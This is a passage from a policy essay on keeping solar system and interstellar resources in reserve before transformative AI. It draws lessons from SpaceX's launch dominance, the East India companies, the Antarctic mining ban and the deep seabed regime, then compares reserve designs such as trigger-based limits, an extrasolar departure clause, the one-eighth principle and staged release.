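In most of these cases, the government that licensed the project is best placed to act. In *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) explain why it might not want to. They calculate that SpaceX's share of all mass launched into orbit rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025. Its share of American launches by mass was 94%. Reusable rockets are cheapest when they fly often, and SpaceX created its own demand by building the Starlink internet network, which accounted for 72% of its launches in 2025.

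Marcuzzi and Terzi compare the company with the East India companies, which European governments used to gain trade and power overseas. The English company received its charter in 1600 and could make treaties, govern territory and wage war. Governments hesitated to restrain these companies because a rival country might benefit. Many politicians had also invested in them. When members of parliament considered taking over the English company in the 1690s, nearly a quarter owned its shares, and they voted against it.

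Reform tended to come after crises. A banking crisis in 1772 left the English company short of credit, and parliament put a government-appointed governor-general in charge the next year. Britain took direct control of the company's territories only in 1858, after famine and financial trouble. The Dutch company was effectively bankrupt when the state nationalised it in 1795. These examples support the claim, but they are few, and companies that governments restrained early would be less likely to become famous.

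Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge that space companies have no armies and govern no conquered people, but argue that monopoly, weak law and rivalry between states can still give a company a lot of power. In 2025 Donald Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and Elon Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. The dispute showed that the government depended on SpaceX, but also that the company had reasons to back down.

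If reform usually waits for a crisis, rapid growth is a serious problem, because a crisis over space resources might come only after one company had taken most of them. Britain took 85 years to go from its first major intervention to its takeover, but the land was still there to govern. Marcuzzi and Terzi doubt that governments will deliberately weaken their leading companies, so they suggest milder steps, such as paying to keep a second launch provider in business, attaching conditions to public contracts and putting a government representative on the board.

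### What the existing treaty can still do

The treaty is stronger than critics can make it sound, because Article VI makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space. Space lawyer Gregory Radisic told Newsweek, in an interview about the million satellites, that the United States remains responsible for SpaceX's activities and must have "due regard" for other states. He also said that the law was not designed for constellations of this size and that domestic licensing alone should not settle the matter.

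State responsibility has had some practical effect. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada asked for 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million. In 2018 the American company Swarm Technologies launched four small satellites from India after the FCC had refused permission. The commission fined it $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit. Payments of this size may deter an ordinary business, but they would matter little to a company that expected to control much of the Sun's output.

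Broad wording can also be an advantage. Article II of the 1967 treaty bans appropriation "by any other means", so it can cover appropriation by self-copying mines even if its drafters did not foresee them. States could agree, without amending the treaty, that using up a large asteroid or crowding everyone else out of an orbit counts as appropriation. They would still have to agree on what counts as large or crowded, and the companies and governments that benefit from the present uncertainty would have little reason to help.

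A clear violation would give other states grounds to act together, but a careful operator would avoid one. It could mine, build and occupy orbits for decades without claiming to own anything, and its government could defend each step as lawful use. Other states might then spend the time they had left arguing about whether anyone had broken the rules. Clearer wording would therefore also help enforcement, if states agreed on it before the growth began.

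Under the general law of state responsibility, a state injured by a breach may suspend some of its own obligations towards the offender, for instance by halting trade it had promised to allow, but even a clear breach does not by itself permit it to respond with force. Halting trade could hurt a company that still bought its chips and solar panels on Earth, but it would do much less to one whose machines made their own.

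## Antarctica and the deep seabed as precedents

Governments have twice written rules for a vast territory before anyone could exploit it on a large scale. They froze claims to Antarctica in 1959 and banned mining there in 1991, and nobody has mined there since. For the deep seabed, they created an international body to license mining, but the United States stayed out and is now considering issuing its own permits.

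### How the Antarctic Treaty froze claims

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica. Three of the claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British landing party. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but, as Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* notes, each kept a "basis of claim", or grounds for making its own claim later.

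Twelve states, including all nine of these, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Under Article IV, a state that joins does not give up its claim, its grounds for making one or its refusal to recognise anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Argentina and Britain can therefore both continue to claim the Antarctic Peninsula, but neither strengthens its legal case by building another base.

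The signatories gave up little by agreeing to the freeze. The claimants conceded nothing, and scientists from any member country could work anywhere on the continent. The treaty also bans military bases and lets the main parties inspect each other's stations at any time, so neither superpower had to fear that the other was arming the continent. The negotiators left minerals out because the subject would have reopened the question of who owned the land.

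### From a mining regime to a mining ban

The question of mining in Antarctica came up again after oil prices rose in the 1970s. The consultative parties, the states with a vote under the treaty, spent six years negotiating a convention to regulate mining and finished in June 1988. A commission would have had to agree by consensus before anyone could open an area to mining. According to the preamble of the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, the rules had to be acceptable both to states with claims and to states that recognised none.

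The convention could enter into force only if every claimant joined, so Australia or France could block it alone. In early 1989 an Argentine supply ship ran aground and leaked fuel near an American station in Antarctica, and the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. Australia and France turned against the convention that year and pushed for full environmental protection instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*.

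The result was the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, usually called the Madrid Protocol, which came into force in January 1998. Article 7 prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. People often call this a 50-year ban, but Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that it has no time limit. Until 2048, the consultative parties can change it only unanimously. After that, any of them can call a review conference, and lifting the ban would require three things:

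- A majority of all parties must adopt the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991.
- Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify it, including every one of those 26.
- A binding set of rules for deciding whether and how mining may take place must be in force.

Each of the 26 will therefore still have a veto after 2048. However, if a conference adopts a change that does not enter into force within three years, any party can give notice and leave the protocol two years later. The United States wanted a way out of this kind before it would sign. A party could leave this way around 2053 at the earliest, and only after most of the other parties had voted for a change.

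In June 2016 the consultative parties, by then 29, unanimously resolved to keep the mining ban, as Offshore Energy's *Antarctic Treaty Parties Stand Firm behind Antarctic Mining Ban* reports. This promise was easy to make because nobody had found a deposit that would be profitable to mine.

### The common heritage of mankind

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should belong to all of humanity. Two years later the General Assembly declared that states and companies must not exploit it until an international regime existed. The resolution came close to making the seabed a reserve, but it was not binding. It passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the United States voted against it.

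The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the international seabed and its minerals the "common heritage of mankind", a phrase that the Moon Agreement also uses. No state may claim any part of this seabed, and nobody may acquire rights to its minerals except under the convention's rules. The parties must share the economic benefits of mining fairly. The convention created the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to license mining. A company from a rich country generally has to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and the ISA sets one aside for developing countries or for its own future mining company.

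Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention. His administration objected to limits on how much companies could mine, to a requirement that they sell technology to the ISA's mining company, and to the lack of a guaranteed American say in decisions. It also disliked a clause that let other states later amend the mining rules without American consent. Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, which lets the government license American companies to mine in international waters. Congress said in the act, as it later did in its 2015 law on space mining, that the United States was not claiming sovereignty. Several allies passed similar laws and agreed to respect each other's licences.

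To win these countries over, negotiators rewrote much of the seabed regime in 1994. They dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and let groups of states on the ISA's 36-member Council block decisions. They also guaranteed the United States a seat if it joined. Other members are still keeping that seat available; in July 2026 they elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that it would step aside for the United States, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). America's main allies joined in the 1990s, but the full Senate has never voted on the convention.

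### The unfinished mining code

The ISA has rules for exploration and has issued 31 exploration contracts, but it has not finished the rules for commercial mining that it began working on in 2014. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, used a clause that gave the Council two years to finish them. The Council missed the deadline. In July 2026 its members still disagreed about how to share the benefits and about other issues. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) quotes an observer who said the rules would not be adopted in 2026. Talks resume in March 2027.

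Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause, mainly because scientists know little about life on the deep seabed. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom are among them, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The ISA has not adopted a moratorium. Commercial mining has still not begun, because the rules are unfinished and the business is unproven. Companies that had expected to mine by now have reason to look for another route.

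### The American departure

On 24 April 2025 Donald Trump signed *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (White House, 2025), an executive order that called for mineral supplies "independent of foreign adversary control". Most of it concerns American waters, but Derrig and Hassanali (2025), in *Understanding Executive Order 14285*, point to two paragraphs on the international seabed that revive the 1980 act. They think these paragraphs were probably added after The Metals Company lobbied for them, and that the order continues the earlier American approach. The company's American subsidiary applied for permits within days of the order.

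The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles US seabed mining applications, announced in 2026 that The Metals Company's combined application for exploration and mining fully complied with its information requirements. NOAA held a hearing on 13 October, and the company expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA has also certified a separate application to explore about 122,000 square kilometres, which is a step towards a licence. Two conservation groups sued over that certification in September, arguing that NOAA had withheld relevant documents from the public.

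Other companies have followed The Metals Company. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports that in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, the areas companies have sought or hold under American law are about half as large as those the ISA has designated for mining. Some of these American areas overlap with ISA contract areas, with sites the ISA has set aside for developing countries, or with each other.

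The ISA has struggled to respond. In 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries were breaking their exploration contracts, and two of the subsidiaries took the ISA to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July 2026 the tribunal's seabed chamber let the inquiry continue but told the ISA to respect the companies' right to due process. Two days later the ISA's Council extended one subsidiary's contract by five years. The company thus kept its exclusive rights under the ISA while asking the United States for permission to mine many of the same areas. ISA members also failed to agree whether to ask the chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention.

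Many ISA members say that American permits would break international law. The United States answers that it never joined the convention and that mining is a freedom of the high seas. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law would still oblige the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental harm beforehand. Even if that is right, other governments would have to press the country to comply. They could also refuse to recognise a miner's title to its metal, which would hurt a company that needed foreign buyers or refineries.

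### Why Antarctica has held better

| Condition | Antarctica | Deep seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what states forgo | Low so far | Potentially high, but unproven |
| Actors able to exploit it | A few states with polar fleets | A growing number of companies and states |
| Ease of detection | High | High |
| Prior claimants | Seven states | None |
| Leading state outside the regime | No | The United States |

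Ease of detection does little to explain the difference, because mining would be hard to hide in either place. A mine in Antarctica would need ships and a port, and a seabed mining ship has to stay above its site for long periods. The American applicants have not tried to hide anyway, and NOAA publishes notices of their applications.

Value matters more, although it is hard to measure. S&P Global (2025) cites a US Geological Survey estimate that the Clarion-Clipperton Zone holds more cobalt and manganese than all known deposits on land. Yet *U.S. Holds Historic Deep-Sea Mining Lease Sale* (Schuler, 2026) reports that when the United States auctioned seabed leases in its own waters in November 2026, the high bids came to $6 million for 31.5 million acres. That is about 19 cents an acre, though leaseholders would normally owe more once they started mining. The American government acted mainly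 to depend less on rivals, so a state may break with a regime for strategic reasons long before mining is clearly profitable.

American absence caused little trouble for three decades because hardly anyone was ready to mine. It began to matter once an administration wanted the minerals and a company was ready to apply. Other companies quickly followed, and Northey (2026) reports in *‘Dot-com boom’?* that eight were seeking American permits in national or international waters by May 2026.

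Antarctica's claimants have helped to keep miners out. Each had a territorial claim to protect, and the 1988 convention gave each a veto. The deep seabed had no claimants, but the ISA's exploration contracts have since given companies an interest in mining it. Greenpeace told the ISA that data The Metals Company's subsidiaries gathered under their contracts had informed the American applications.

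If states fail to agree, the Antarctic mining ban stays in place, but the seabed is left without a finished mining code, which strengthens the case for bypassing the ISA.

Two cases cannot show which condition matters most, especially since almost all of the conditions are more favorable in Antarctica. The Antarctic ban also hasn't faced a serious test. If geologists found a deposit there that a major power badly wanted, the protocol might come under the same strain as the seabed regime.

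### The Moon, asteroids and other stars

The Moon is the part of space most like Antarctica. Few states can land there, large works would be hard to hide, and the leading space powers all belong to the Outer Space Treaty. Asteroids are more like the seabed. There are many of them, activity on them would be harder to monitor, and US law already gives companies rights to what they extract. To keep a probe from reaching another star, states would have to detect and stop it before it left or soon afterwards.

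Transformative AI would change the value of resources in Antarctica, the deep seabed and space. Antarctica's mining ban has lasted while states gave up little by obeying it, and states would now give up very little by agreeing not to use asteroids or other stars. But the seabed regime also dates from a time when mining was a distant prospect, and that did not protect it once the United States wanted the minerals. A reserve in space would have to survive a far greater rise in value, possibly within a few years.

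The number of actors able to start an industry in space could also change quickly. Many companies might be able to do it if launching a small set of self-copying machines were enough. But if one country had outgrown the rest, it might be the only actor that mattered, and the others would have little to threaten it with.

No state has a recognised claim in space, so negotiators would have no old disputes to set aside, but there would also be no claimants with a stake in blocking a bad arrangement. Negotiators could still borrow from Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty by agreeing that nothing a state builds while a reserve is in force will count towards its later share. States would then gain no legal advantage by rushing, but one that broke the reserve would still have the material and power it had taken. A growing swarm of solar collectors would make its owner much stronger, which an Antarctic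 research station does not.

The analogy fails most clearly on speed. The area that The Metals Company wants to explore under its separate application holds about a billion tonnes of nodules, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Certifies TMC USA's USA B Exploration License Application*. At ten million tonnes a year, a mine would take a century to clear it, so other states could argue for decades and still save most of the nodules. Self-copying mines on an asteroid could leave those states only a couple of years to act.

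The leading powers have accepted the ban on national appropriation in space, which gives space a better start than the seabed had, but a reserve would need new promises about resources. The 1994 changes to the seabed regime brought in America's allies but not the United States, so even large concessions might not persuade the state whose participation matters most.

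## Proposals to hold resources in reserve

A reserve consists of space resources that nobody may claim or use until an agreed date, condition or decision. Designing one means choosing which resources it covers, how long it lasts, what ends it and who may grant exceptions. These choices affect one another. For example, a reserve that covered the whole solar system would need generous exceptions to allow useful activities on the Moon, while one that covered only other stars might need hardly any.

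In their simplest form, the main proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What it covers | How long it lasts | What ends it | Who may grant exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Large claims or uses | No fixed term | Approval, case by case | The approving states |
| Extrasolar clause | Travel to other stars and claims there | No fixed term | International agreement | States jointly, with verified science exempt |
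| One-eighth principle | Seven-eighths of the solar system's resources | Indefinitely | Nothing built in | Nobody |
| Release by date | 90% at first, then less | Centuries to millennia or longer | The calendar | Nobody |
| Release by distance | Everything beyond 1,000 light-years | Until each region's turn | A later decision for each region | Nobody |

### Bans, limits and approval

MacAskill's essay for Forethought on improving the long-run future lists several kinds of restriction, though he warns that he has not vetted his ideas deeply and that some may do harm. States could ban anyone from owning or using certain types or quantities of space resources, or require approval from many countries before anyone claims or uses them. They could also settle for non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, or for widely shared norms. Any of these could apply to objects in orbit, or to resources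 elsewhere in the solar system or beyond it. A treaty could set the limits, but so could the leading countries, especially the United States, whose decisions might become precedents.

American policy is moving away from holding space resources in reserve. On election night in November 2026, President Trump issued a proclamation asserting America's right to develop and settle the solar system under American law (Dinner 2026, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*). Later that month, the FCC approved SpaceX's million satellites. The European Southern Observatory, which runs large telescopes in Chile, expressed dismay (Gough 2026, *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*). Limits on satellites could therefore win support from people who have no interest in who will own the galaxy. But the number of satellites an actor has is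 a poor measure of its power, because one very large array could collect more sunlight than a million small ones. A limit meant to stop one actor from dominating would have to apply to the energy collected or the material processed.

A limit can also favour whoever is already ahead. If states froze activity in orbit at today's level, the United States would still account for most of it. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, 2026) considers whether the United States could use its lead in launches to "pull up the ladder". A freeze would give the United States part of the same advantage by law.

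A complete ban on industry in space would instead favour whoever led on Earth. The podcast also discusses whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. A ban would rule out such a lead, so a country that expected to need one would have good reason not to sign. Negotiators could reduce both problems by dividing the permitted amount among states in advance, so that a country without rockets still held a quota it could lease out. The leader would give up more this way, and would probably agree only while still unsure of winning.

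A rule requiring prior approval would have almost no effect if states could approve their own projects. It would be close to a ban if the UN space committee had to approve them, because the committee works by consensus and any of its 110 members could block a project.

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, found a workable position between these extremes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its voting rules. The United States started in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If 60 days passed without agreement on matters such as the budget or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada,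 Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the United States could then proceed with their support even if Europe objected. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

A body that approved space projects could likewise require its leading state to win some support from others, but it could hardly use the same voting shares, since China would not join an organisation in which the United States held a permanent majority.

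### Rules that wait for a trigger

MacAskill also suggests "if… then" agreements, in which states agree now to restrictions that take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks governments do not discuss large-scale expansion seriously, presumably because they consider it vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years. A conditional rule would suit such governments because they would expect never to have to obey it. It would also leave companies free to operate in the meantime.

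However, the 1% threshold could be crossed for harmless reasons and could miss the activity it was meant to catch. Brookings' estimate for 2025 puts the space economy at around half a percent of world output. If satellite television, navigation and internet service alone made it grow four percentage points faster than the world economy each year, it would reach 1% in about 17 years. Meanwhile, a mine that used all its output to build more mines would sell nothing, so it might barely show up in the statistics.

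A physical measure would work better. For example, the restrictions could start once any operator had 1,000 tonnes of machinery built from local material. With the 100-tonne mine on an asteroid of 73 million tonnes, doubling every seven months, they would take effect after about two years, more than nine years before the asteroid was gone. If the mine doubled every month, they would take effect sixteen months before the asteroid was gone.

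An intelligence explosion would probably give earlier warning, since Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to come after it. But it would begin as a change in how a few companies do research, and the state that hosted the leading company would have the strongest motive to deny that it had begun. The parties would need to agree beforehand on a measure, such as the time AI software takes to double in efficiency, and companies would have to report it. A false alarm would do little harm if the restrictions applied only to very large projects.

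A trigger that only obliged governments to start talking would be of little use, even if it went off on time. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare a century of technological change in ten years to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elections, parliamentary sessions and treaty conferences would keep to their usual calendars. The restriction should therefore start automatically, with negotiations afterwards about whether to lift it. A state that wanted to go ahead would also then have to persuade the others.

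A hidden project, such as a solar swarm disguised as mining, could still get past a trigger. Finding such a project is a matter of enforcement, but the choice of trigger affects how hard that is. Inspectors could check a rule about machinery or waste heat from a distance, while a rule about revenue or software would require access to a company's records.

If the restrictions did take effect, they would also slow events on Earth. MacAskill estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources in the near term could make an industrial explosion stop at a level about nine orders of magnitude lower, because industry would be limited to the sunlight that reaches Earth.

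### Permission to leave the solar system

MacAskill's most specific suggestion is a clause that negotiators could add to any new space law or treaty. It would make travel beyond the solar system, or any claim to resources there, conditional on international agreement. In another version, a craft could leave only if inspectors had verified that its purpose was science and not acquiring resources. He thinks such a clause could pass without much pushback. The idea resembles the agreement on settlement probes that he and Moorhouse proposed.

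Adopting the clause today would mean giving up almost nothing. Five spacecraft are leaving the solar system, all of them scientific, and the fastest, Voyager 1, would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. No company's business plan depends on leaving the solar system. The American proclamation, as Dinner describes it, is about the solar system, so even the present administration could accept the clause without giving up what it has claimed.

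The part about travel matters more than the part about claims, because a self-copying probe could take over a star system without anyone making a legal claim. A rule on departures would stop the probe before launch, while governments still have some power over it.

The exemption for science would be hard to write because a machine that could start a settlement might be very small. Armstrong and Sandberg's preferred estimate is 30 grams, so it could be hidden inside almost any research craft, and inspectors could not rely on size to detect it. They might instead insist that science probes have no way to slow down, since a probe that flies past a star can still take pictures but cannot start a settlement. Breakthrough Starshot, announced in 2016, planned such a flyby of Alpha Centauri using sails that weighed a few grams and travelled at a fifth of the speed of light. States would still want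 to know where these probes were aimed, because one gram at that speed carries as much energy as about 440 tonnes of TNT.

Astronomers would learn much more from a probe that stopped, built a telescope from local rock and sent back observations for centuries than from one that only flew past. But that probe would have nearly everything a settler needs, and its owner could send it new instructions long after the inspection. The safest rule would allow flybys after inspection and require broad consent for any probe able to stop or build.

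The clause would delay an irreversible step, but it would not prevent an actor from taking over the solar system while the ban was in force. That actor would have far more energy than its rivals when the ban ended, and over long distances that energy would matter more than launching early.

### The one-eighth principle

*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), by the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan, proposes that people use at most one-eighth of the solar system's resources and leave the rest alone. Elvis and Milligan devised this rule for a different purpose, but it would also keep some of the solar system open after transformative AI. The limit would still allow a great deal of use, since they estimate that an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore.

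Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth because people are bad at noticing exponential growth until it is nearly over. If total use keeps doubling, it goes from an eighth to a quarter, then to a half, then to everything, so the "tripwire" leaves three doublings in which to change course. They assume that use grows by 3.5% a year, about as fast as iron use has grown since the industrial revolution began. At that rate it doubles every 20 years. Humanity would reach the tripwire in 400 years and would then have 60 years to move to an economy that no longer needed more material each year.

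Those 400 years contain about twenty doublings. Faster growth shortens both periods in proportion:

| Doubling time | Time to reach one-eighth | Time from one-eighth to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 400 years | 60 years |
| 1 year | 20 years | 3 years |
| 7 months | 12 years | 21 months |
| 1 month | 20 months | 3 months |

Three years of warning is less time than the UN working group has to draft non-binding principles. If T is the doubling time and f is the fraction at which the limit applies, the warning time is T × log₂(1/f). If the industry doubled every year, keeping the original 60 years of warning would require a limit of 2⁻⁶⁰, or about two tonnes of rock from the asteroid belt.

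No one would accept a two-tonne limit, but a limit could be much higher than that and still far below an eighth. One-millionth of the asteroid belt is 2.4 trillion tonnes, about as much material as humanity extracts on Earth in 24 years at the current rate. A limit at that level would leave twenty doublings instead of three, which would give states 20 years to respond if use doubled every year.

A low limit of this kind also answers much of the complaint that reserves would deter useful activity. Companies hope to make rocket fuel from lunar ice and metal parts from asteroids, but unwritten rules can scare off investors, as the L5 Society warned about the Moon Agreement. A published limit is easier to plan around than a promise of future rules, and none of today's mining companies would approach a trillion tonnes. The limit would not protect small, valuable places such as the sunlit areas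 near the Moon's south pole, which one base could fill, so those places would need their own limits.

Sunlight needs a separate limit as well. One-millionth of the Sun's output is 19 million times humanity's energy use, easily enough to make one country dominant. An eighth of the output would be more than two trillion times humanity's use. A limit on the total mass used would be even weaker, because an eighth of the mass of the planets is about a thousand times the mass of Mercury, and Armstrong and Sandberg needed only one Mercury for a complete swarm. The original principle was meant to preserve wilderness and avoid running out of resources, and it could do both while a single actor took the entire permitted share. To prevent dominance, states would have to set the limit relative to what everyone else has, and then divide the permitted amount.

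Elvis and Milligan want the principle in place centuries before it would restrict anyone, since agreement should be easier before companies and governments have interests to defend. Experience with the deep seabed supports this argument, because the companies that obtained exploration contracts there now have a stake in mining.

### Rules that expire

Any limit that states choose now might turn out to be wrong. MacAskill therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions have reauthorisation clauses, which end them after a set period unless lawmakers renew them. One of his worries is that AI could enforce even a badly written rule forever. He lists the use of space resources among the questions for which temporary commitments seem most attractive.

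Thomas Jefferson made an early case for such clauses in a letter to James Madison in 1789. "The earth belongs always to the living generation", he wrote, so every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He based the number on mortality tables, which showed that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years. After that, the people who had agreed to a law would no longer be a majority. Madison replied that if property rights lapsed on a known date, people would fight over them as the date approached.

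Madison's objection applies especially strongly to a reserve. When an ordinary law expires, people usually go back to what they did before it. If a reserve expired with nothing to replace it, the strongest actor could take whatever it wanted, perhaps permanently. That actor would have a strong incentive to block renewal and wait for the reserve to expire. An expiry clause meant to keep options open could therefore cause the lock-in that the reserve was supposed to prevent.

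States could avoid this by putting the end date on permissions instead. A licence to mine an asteroid might last 20 years, after which the site would return to the reserve unless the parties renewed the licence. The formula for sharing out quotas could expire too. The ban on unlicensed use would continue until the parties agreed on something else, much as the Antarctic mining ban does. The danger is that a few states could keep the reserve closed long after most people wanted it open, though that would be easier to correct than a mistaken division of the solar system.

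How long the period should last depends on what the time is for. MacAskill mentions 20 years as an example, but also suggests measuring the period in "subjective" time, so that a law might end after computers had done a certain amount of work. If a rule lasted for as much computation as the world would do in 20 years at the present rate, and that rate doubled every year, the rule would run out in less than four years. This would make sense if AI systems were doing most of the deliberating and people trusted the results. It would be a bad way to protect time for voters and parliaments, because they would not think any faster.

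Intelsat shows how a temporary agreement can work. Its founders wanted satellites in orbit quickly, so they signed interim agreements in 1964 that favoured the United States. In return, the United States committed to negotiating permanent terms later. Talks began in February 1969, the members settled a text in May 1971, and it came into force in February 1973. The new terms capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. MacAskill thinks making the first agreements temporary helped bring other countries in.

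The interim agreements stayed in force until the new ones replaced them, so there was never a gap in which anyone could seize the network. They also set conditions for the later talks, including that the final terms protect the members' investments. A reserve could start the same way, with a quick provisional deal and a fixed date for talks. But the network's permanent terms took effect four years after talks on them began, and an industry that doubled every year would grow sixteenfold in that time.

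The United States also had reasons to keep its word, since it wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War and a global network needed ground stations in other countries. An actor whose machines could make everything they needed would depend much less on its partners. For the Intelsat method to work with space resources, the early agreement would have to prevent anyone from becoming that independent before the second round of talks.

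### Releasing resources in stages

States could also decide at the start to open a reserve in stages. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents its main scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on space governance, which the project files under "Speculative Analysis", floats the idea of distributing 10% of space resources now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on.

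Releasing resources in stages limits the damage one bad decision can do. If the first distribution proved unfair or foolish, people could use a different method for the next. They would also have less reason to fight over the first round, since 90% of the resources would remain. If each date after the first century were ten times further off than the one before, the last tenth would become available in ten billion years. By then, the expansion of space would have made most of the galaxies we can now reach unreachable, so the later dates would need to be closer together.

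The plan suits distant stars better than the solar system. A tenth of the Sun's output is nearly two trillion times humanity's energy use. If one actor received most of that first tenth, the other nine tenths would be safe only as long as that actor left them alone. The first stage would have to be much smaller, or divided widely enough that no recipient could overpower the others.

One critic of the supplement would divide the reserve by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now, and a future competition or civic process would assign each further 1,000-light-year shell. The first region contains about ten million stars, roughly one ten-thousandth of the Milky Way. The critic accepts that early owners might use their holdings to improve their own abilities, and that later rounds would then have to be adjusted to stay fair.

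Reserving resources by distance has a practical advantage over reserving a percentage, because nobody can use a remote shell soon anyway. If each shell were a thousand light-years thick and people assigned one every thousand years, the boundary of the open region would move outward at the speed of light, so a probe that left today could never get ahead of it. The wait would not delay settlement at all if probes could leave before anyone had decided whom they would serve. But their builders would have to give up control of them, and a builder who secretly kept control would hold distant stars before they were assigned. Release by distance would therefore still need a rule about what may leave the solar system.

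## What waiting would gain and what it would cost

A reserve keeps resources out of use, possibly for centuries, so its supporters have to show that people would do something valuable with the time. Most say people would use it to work out how the resources should be used. Estimates of how much value the delay would lose range from very low to very high, depending on the ethical view.

### The long reflection

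The philosopher Toby Ord gave this idea its best-known form in *The Precipice* (2020), which divides humanity's future into three phases. In the first, people reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a low level and keep it there, which Ord calls existential security. In the second, the long reflection, they "reflect upon what we truly desire". They take large irreversible steps, such as spreading through the galaxy, only in the third.

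MacAskill had already used the term "long reflection" in 2018, in interviews quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview suggested perhaps a million years. He said that for a civilisation that might last billions of years, 10,000 years is like a few minutes' thought before choosing a career.

The case for waiting starts from the likelihood that we are badly wrong about morality. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* argues that settlers a few centuries ago might have taken slavery into space, and that today's might take factory farming. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a population good. Suppose settlers create 10²⁰ minds, each with a welfare of 1 on some scale. Under totalism, which adds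 up everyone's welfare, the total value is +10²⁰. Critical-level theories first subtract a threshold from each life's welfare. With a threshold of 2, each life counts as −1 and the total is −10²⁰.

The case for waiting also requires that reflection can reduce such disagreement and that settling space before reflecting would make mistakes hard to correct. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wants to postpone irreversible changes until people understand morality well enough to be confident that the changes are in the right direction. As Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* explains, he worries that early space settlement could lock in one set of values, because the first settlers would establish the norms, laws and distribution of power.

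MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a society that may not yet know what the best future would be but is likely to end up close to it. The long reflection is one version of it. He thinks a society benefits from wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war, whatever it later decides to do, just as a teenager who has not chosen a career benefits from a good education. He also wants to keep a wide range of futures possible, which a reserve would help to do.

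All this matters less if nearly any decent society would achieve most of what is valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would not, because the best futures may be what *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* calls "an extremely narrow target".

### The price of a century

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space colonization. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a second. If ten billion biological people lived around each star instead of simulated minds, the loss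 would still be over ten trillion lives a second.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed because the resources would last for billions of years. If they lasted only one billion, raising the chance that people ever use them by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of use.

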